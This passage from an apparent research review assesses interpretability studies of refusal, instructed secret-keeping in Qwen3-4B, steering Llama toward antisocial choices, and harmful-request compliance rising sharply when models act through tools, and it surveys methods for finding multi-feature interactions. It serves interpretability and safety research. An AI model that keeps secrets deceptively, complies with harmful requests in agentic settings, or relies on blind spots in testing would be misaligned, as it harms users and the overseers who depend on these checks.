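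A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that earlier layers determine that the model will refuse, and the last layers then determine the reason.

Their prompts don't test whether recognising danger requires a combination of features. The safety prompts and their harmless versions make the same form of request and differ only in the sensitive part, so a probe could succeed by detecting sensitive targets without relating them to what the user wants to do.

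### One feature that starts a refusal

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a single SAE feature that can start a refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. The study used factual questions the model had answered wrongly. Without steering, none of 30 answers was set to begin with a typical refusal opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Adding the feature's direction made all 30 begin that way.

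Only about a third of the responses became refusals, though, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to write the opening words, without touching its activations, led to refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to control the opening words and little else. The refusals were also all knowledge refusals, and Kazei didn't test whether the same feature starts safety refusals.

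The result is also a reason to be cautious about feature labels. Another feature, associated with apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction produced no apologies. A researcher who selected features by when they were active would have chosen both, although only one had the expected effect on the opening.

### A pair of features for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, claim that two features interact. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted every answer that withheld the word as deceptive, so they were studying whether the model kept a secret as instructed, which it could do without saying anything false.

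The researchers took the ten most frequent features from a list of 112, which repeats some features, including one that appears three times under different labels. Two of the ten, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into more of the others than any other feature did. The researchers steered with this pair and compared it with all 28 pairs from the other eight features.

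Subtracting the chosen pair made the model reveal the word in 100% of the cases where it had withheld it, compared with an average of 45.8% for the other pairs. Adding the pair made the model withhold the word in 17.3% of the cases where it had revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. Lim and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for both results. But if they compared the chosen pair only with 28 other pairs, even ranking first would give a $p$-value of $1/29$, or about 0.03.

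More importantly, they report no results for either feature alone, so one feature might produce the entire effect, or each might produce half. They also leave out the 16 pairs that combine one of the two features with one of the other eight. The study therefore can't support its claim to reveal interactions "not seen when features are examined alone".

If anything, the features' effects seem to overlap in the published results. Adding all ten features made the model withhold the word in 21% of cases. If the effects of pairs added up, the chosen pair and four average pairs would make it withhold the word in $17.3 + 4 \times 3.7 = 32.1\%$ of cases. Adding the ten features also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had originally withheld it, so steering this strongly may simply disrupt the model.

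### Antisocial features together and apart

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tested features separately and together. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to answer personality questions as a manipulative character and as a kind one, then chose three SAE features that best separated the two sets of answers. The features' labels concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

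The main test had 12 everyday scenarios, such as deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage. The model rated its choices from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more antisocial behaviour. The average was 1.38 without steering. Steering the three features raised it by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 separately and by 0.77 together. The separate effects add up to 0.85, which is more than the combined effect, although Berg and Lulla write that the combined effect exceeded the sum.

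They also used moral dilemmas in which harming someone brought either a small or a large benefit. The table compares the effects on all three measures.

| Measure | Sum of separate increases | Increase with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial choices, 1–5 scale | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Harm accepted for little benefit | 26 points | 28 points |
| Harm accepted for a large benefit | 56 points | 30 points |

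The last two rows are in percentage points. The effects nearly add up on the first two measures but fall well short on the third, where one feature alone had as large an effect as all three together.

Each condition had only five trials. If scores with a single feature varied as much as scores without steering, the standard error of the gap between 0.77 and 0.85 would be about 0.07, nearly as large as the gap. The trials also repeated the same 12 scenarios, so this calculation doesn't account for how much the result would change with different scenarios.

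Individual scenarios give better evidence of interaction than the average does. The score for letting a useful misunderstanding continue stayed near 2.0 with any single feature but rose to 3.6 with all three. The score for retaliating against an insult rose from 2.0 to at most 2.4 with one feature and to 3.4 with all three. On these two scenarios, the combined effect exceeded the sum by roughly 2.6 points in total. Since the overall average fell slightly short of the sum, the other ten scenarios must together have fallen short by about 3.6 points, so interactions in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average.

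Even so, the results in these two scenarios may only reflect stronger steering. Berg and Lulla steered each feature at a strength of 0.4, so steering three features changed the model more in total than steering one. When they halved the strength of all three, the average rose by only 0.22, compared with 0.77 at full strength. The effect is therefore far from proportional to steering strength, and a single feature at a higher strength, which the study did not test, might have changed the same two scenarios.

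Berg and Lulla also tried three features whose labels matched words such as "narcissistic". These changed how the model described its own personality but not its choices in the scenarios. Someone who selected features by label alone would have missed the ones that affected behaviour, whether or not those features interact.

### "Synergy heads" and hallucination

The study of hallucination in image-and-text models, *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, scores each attention head by masking the image, the text or both. If $D$ is how much the head's output changes, the synergy score is

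$$D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{both}}.$$

This score has the same form as the interaction between two units under ablation, with the image and the text in place of the units. It is a difference between altered runs, not an atom of a PID, and the paper states that it "is not the true synergy measure". If the changes approximate mutual information, the score would equal synergy minus redundancy for the image and text inputs to a single head.

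The paper's main claim is that these heads rely too little on the image when the model hallucinates. In two models, about 44% of the heads' image and text information came from the image for correct words, compared with 31% for hallucinated ones. Rebalancing the heads in LLaVA-1.5 towards an image share of 50% reduced the proportion of captions that mentioned nonexistent objects from 51.0% to 36.9%.

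However, setting the share to 30%, about the level measured during hallucination, also reduced hallucinations to 39.0%. If a low share caused them, this setting shouldn't have helped nearly as much. Some of the benefit probably comes from another effect of the intervention, such as keeping the share constant.

### Detection, explanation and assurance

Whether joint computation matters depends on the researcher's goal. Detecting a behaviour may require only one reliable signal, however the network computed it. Explaining the behaviour requires knowing what produces that signal and how the model uses it. Showing that nothing was missed requires ruling out other ways the model could produce the same behaviour, including combinations of features that nobody has thought to test.

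Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) show in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that detecting harmfulness in a model's activations can fall far short of explaining whether the model refuses. They gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through software tools. Probes could detect harmfulness from the activations in both settings, but refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools.

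Rodríguez and colleagues found that a model needed a much stronger harmfulness signal before it refused when it had tools than when it didn't. The neurons that contributed most to that signal also differed between the two settings. A harmfulness detector could work in both settings, but it wouldn't explain why the model refused in one and complied in the other.

Refusal here depends on harmfulness and setting together. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, half involve tools, the two are independent, and Llama never refuses a harmless request. Harmfulness alone gives 0.326 bits about refusal, the setting alone gives 0.188 bits, and the two together give 0.631 bits. If no atom is negative, at least $0.631 - 0.326 - 0.188 = 0.117$ bits are synergistic. But harmfulness and setting are properties of the request, not features inside the model, and a single feature inside the model could carry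 their combined result.

Assurance is the hardest of the three. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests like those in the tests. If a combination of features causes failures and is rare in the tests but common elsewhere, the failure rate there could be much higher, even if every feature has an accurate label.

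### An experiment that would settle one case

The clearest test would use requests containing two details that are dangerous only in combination, such as a question about using a particular chemical in an enclosed space. A researcher could choose 20 such pairs and write 100 differently worded requests for each. Every request would have four versions, with both details, only the first, only the second, or neither. The test needs a model that refuses only the version with both details, so that refusal is the output of an AND gate.

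The researcher would record SAE features at every layer at the end of the request, before the model starts its answer. The final layers are less informative because they must already represent the opening words of a refusal. The researcher would use half of the wordings to find the single feature and the pair of features that best predict refusal, and to train a linear probe and a nonlinear classifier on all the features. They would then use the other half to measure how much information each of the four provides about refusal.

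With 200 test prompts per ingredient pair, a pair of on/off features would show only about 0.004 bits of apparent synergy by chance, far less than the half bit an AND gate has under MMI or BROJA. Calculating both measures would also show whether the answer depends on which one is used.

The second part of the experiment would test causation. In the dangerous requests, the researcher would remove the first feature of the best pair, the second, both or neither, and in the harmless requests, add them in the same combinations. The main score should be the difference between the logits for refusing and complying, which avoids the sudden jumps in a yes/no outcome. The researcher would also need to check complete answers, since Kazei found that many answers that open like refusals don't go on to refuse. Two controls would address the gaps in the steering studies. One would change a single feature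 by as much as the pair combined, and the other would make equally large changes to other active features.

| Result before the final layers | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One feature predicts refusal as well as all of them do, and removing it stops refusals | Single-feature analysis can find the behaviour |
| No single feature does, but a linear probe does | The dictionary lacks a direction that the activations contain |
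| Only a nonlinear classifier does, and the pair interacts strongly | Several features carry the behaviour jointly |

The answer may differ between layers. If the third result appears in early layers and the first in later ones, single-feature analysis would find the decision but miss how the model reached it. If the third result holds in every layer until the model decides to refuse, it would miss the model's recognition of danger.

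The same design could test deception by replacing refusal with a score for how deceptive the model's answer is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable scale, from 1 for a fully honest answer to 10 for one that states known falsehoods or is clearly meant to mislead. Scoring answers this way would separate deception from keeping a secret when told to, which the transcoder study didn't do.

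## Which methods can find computation that is spread over several features?

A dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 2.1 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples, far too many to test one by one. Researchers have tried to shorten the search by building combinations into the dictionary itself, by tracing links between the features active on one prompt, and by choosing ablations so that they can find the important groups in a few thousand runs. Information measures might also help find the tokens where several units matter jointly, though nobody appears to have used them this way yet.

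### How much sparsity helps

Only a few features are active on any one token. If 64 are active, they form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a researcher could ablate every pair in about 2,000 runs of the model.

Sparsity helps less with claims about the model in general. A billion tokens with 64 active features each would contain the average pair of features about 940 times but the average triple less than once. Real features don't occur together at random, so some triples would be common and most would never appear.

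A researcher who looks only at active features can also miss part of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes "can't answer" features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features become inactive when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that they are inactive.

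### Dictionaries with interaction terms

*PolySAE* adds products of two and three features to the sum that an ordinary SAE uses for reconstruction:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, g_{ijk}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $a_i$ is that feature's own direction, and $b_{ij}$ is a direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the overall weights of the pairs and triples.

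For GPT-2 small and 16,384 features, storing a separate direction for every pair of features would take about 100 billion numbers. A PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared directions, typically 64, which adds about 3% to the size of the dictionary.

One strong interaction joins a "star" feature with a "coffee" feature in text about Starbucks. An ordinary SAE could give Starbucks its own feature, which would hide its connection to "star" and "coffee". It could instead activate the "star" and "coffee" features together, but then it would represent Starbucks the same way as a film star drinking coffee.

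The researchers tested four models of up to 2 billion parameters. They picked the single feature that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and scored how well it classified them. PolySAE features scored about 8 points higher on average than ordinary SAE features (on F1, which runs from 0 to 100). The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 small but only 3 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Because the test uses one feature at a time, it suggests that interaction terms make single features cleaner, which would help feature-by-feature analysis, but it doesn't show that the interaction terms are correct. Reconstruction was no better overall, even though a PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can.

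The strength of a pair's interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. This rules out the possibility that the interaction terms simply count how often features occur together, but it doesn't show that they capture anything more, because random strengths would also have a correlation near zero. Because the directions are built from shared parts, even a pair that never occurs has some interaction strength.

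Better evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the concept their two features implied. It scored 12% of them above 0.9. To interpret that figure, we would need to know what share of pairs with weak interactions also score above 0.9.

The paper also reports that "learned interaction directions" can steer GPT-2, but the experiment added the two features' own directions, $a_i + a_j$, and left out the interaction direction, $b_{ij}$. This steered GPT-2 towards the intended concept better than an ordinary SAE did for 21 of 27 concepts, which again supports the single features more than the interactions.

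A PolySAE also describes the activations at one layer, not what later layers do with them. Suppose one layer represents a chemical and an enclosed space as two separate directions, and a later layer combines them into a danger signal. At the earlier layer, the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activations perfectly, so a PolySAE trained there has no interaction to learn. It could detect the combination only in activations from a layer where the model has already computed it.

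### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs follow the computation from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes a link in the graph:

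$$\text{link from } s \text{ to } t = a_s\, w_{st},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$ and $w_{st}$ is the weight connecting it to feature $t$. Finally, they remove the features and links with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

The method has found features that respond to joint conditions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these features activate others for sums ending in 5. This intermediate step is necessary because each feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

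Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabelled some of these features. They mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature when they looked only at examples of text. They could correct the label because they could check every two-digit addition, but it isn't possible to check every input for a concept like danger.

The links in a graph of features don't show whether a feature needs all its inputs. Suppose a feature receives 1 from each of two earlier features. If its threshold is 1.5, it needs both, and if its threshold is 0.5, either is enough. The graph has the same two links in both cases, so a researcher must check the threshold or ablate the inputs to tell an AND from an OR.

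Freezing attention leaves out another kind of joint computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not that it attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as the right answer.

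These omissions matter because attention multiplies features. An attention head scores each pair of positions, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write that score as a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j\; d_i^{\top} W d_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, and $k_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the key position. The vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ comes from the head's weights. If 100 features are active at each of the two positions, every head has 10,000 feature pairs.

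Kamath and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't, so the result depends on the match between colour and fruit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The method doesn't fully explain attention, because a high score at one position can reduce attention to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing every pair by finding a few shared dimensions along which features at the two positions align.

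Transcoder errors are harder to fix. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and still has a reconstruction error of about 22%. In one test, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was written in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

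### Searching with a few thousand ablations

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for interactions directly, without looking inside the model. They mask parts of the input, such as words or sentences, and record how a score changes. If $S$ is the set of inputs they keep, they write the score as

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over every possible group of inputs and $|S \cap T|$ is the number of its members they keep. Each term depends only on whether that number is odd or even, so it is an XOR. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ terms, but the method assumes that only a few are large.

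SPEX finds the large terms in three steps:

1. It chooses masks that sort the terms into 256 buckets and reveal the total in each. If few terms are large, most of them will be alone in a bucket.
2. It identifies the group behind each large term by repeating the runs with some inputs switched from kept to masked or the reverse. Switching one input reverses the term's sign if the input belongs to the group and changes nothing otherwise. Testing 1,000 inputs separately would take 1,000 rounds, but switching them in sets chosen by an error-correcting code takes about 50 for groups of up to five.
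3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which may leave others alone in their buckets, and repeats.

SPEX predicted the effects of randomly masking inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

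The search still takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, while *ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the results of random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works when large interactions contain smaller ones, as they usually did in two test tasks. Dropping one member from one of the strongest interactions left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

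A pure three-way XOR has no smaller interactions to guide the trees, which is also why parities are hard for networks to learn. ProxySPEX is therefore weakest on the kind of combination that single-feature analysis is most likely to miss. It also discards small terms, keeping only enough to cover 95% of the total squared size, according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). In the earlier example of four separate features and one five-way interaction, each worth 1 point, the four separate features alone account for more than 95%, so ProxySPEX would drop the five-way interaction.

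The same search can use internal units as its inputs, and *ProxySPEX* applied it to attention heads. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* used a similar approach for 16 SAE features at a time, with terms for single features and pairs. With the largest number of masks per input in the *ProxySPEX* experiments, a search over 235 active features would take about 15,000 runs for a single token. A search over all the active features in a prompt of 100 such tokens would take about 2.7 million runs.

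Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) concludes that researchers still struggle to interpret the complex logical combinations SPEX finds, and that SPEX does not suggest how to improve a model's reasoning.

### Decomposing the information at a single token

*Bits and Pieces* (2020) explains that a pointwise PID calculates values for individual outcomes before averaging them. Each token therefore has its own synergy value. A researcher could use these values to find tokens where units work jointly, then study those tokens with ablations or an attribution graph.

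The choice of measure could lead the researcher to examine the wrong tokens. Suppose a request is dangerous only if it mentions both a chemical and an enclosed space, and the two details occur independently. The table gives the synergy in individual requests under two pointwise measures, CCS and SX.

| How common each detail is | Details in the request | CCS (bits) | SX (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
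| 50% of requests | Both | 0 | 0.415 |
| 50% of requests | Only one | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| 1% of requests | Both | 0 | 5.65 |
| 1% of requests | Only one | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Under CCS, the dangerous request never has synergy. If each detail appears in 1% of requests, the first detail raises the probability of danger from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the second raises it to certainty. Each step adds 6.64 bits, so CCS counts them as separate contributions. SX picks out the dangerous request clearly when the details are rare, but not when they are common.

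The closest existing work seems to be *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which decomposes what passages of text contribute to a language model's prediction of a later passage. It blocks attention to some of the passages and compares the resulting probabilities. Because its sources are pieces of text, it doesn't identify a circuit inside the model.

### Choosing between them

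| Method | Main cost | Size of combination | Needs a chosen target? | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | Training a dictionary on hundreds of millions of tokens | Pairs and triples | No | Pairs or triples of labelled features |
| Attribution graph | Training a transcoder, then a modest cost per prompt | Any number of inputs to a feature, but joint effects need extra tests | Yes, an output token | A graph that often has hundreds of nodes |
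| Sparse search | Thousands of runs per prompt | Up to about five in practice | Yes, a score | A list of groups and their effects |
| Pointwise PID | Enough data to estimate joint probabilities | Usually two units | Yes | A few numbers per token, with no mechanism |

Attribution graphs and sparse search would work well together. A graph could reduce millions of features to the few dozen that matter for one output, and the search could then test which of them depend on each other. For a graph with 55 nodes, the search would take about 2,500 runs. Features that act only through attention might be missing from the graph, so the researcher would also need to trace the attention scores.

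This approach requires a prompt that contains the combination. In principle, a researcher could avoid needing one by reading the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that some large weights connect features that are never active together, so those weights never affect the model's behaviour. They filter these out using data on which features occur together. The same filter could remove a dangerous combination that is missing from the data.
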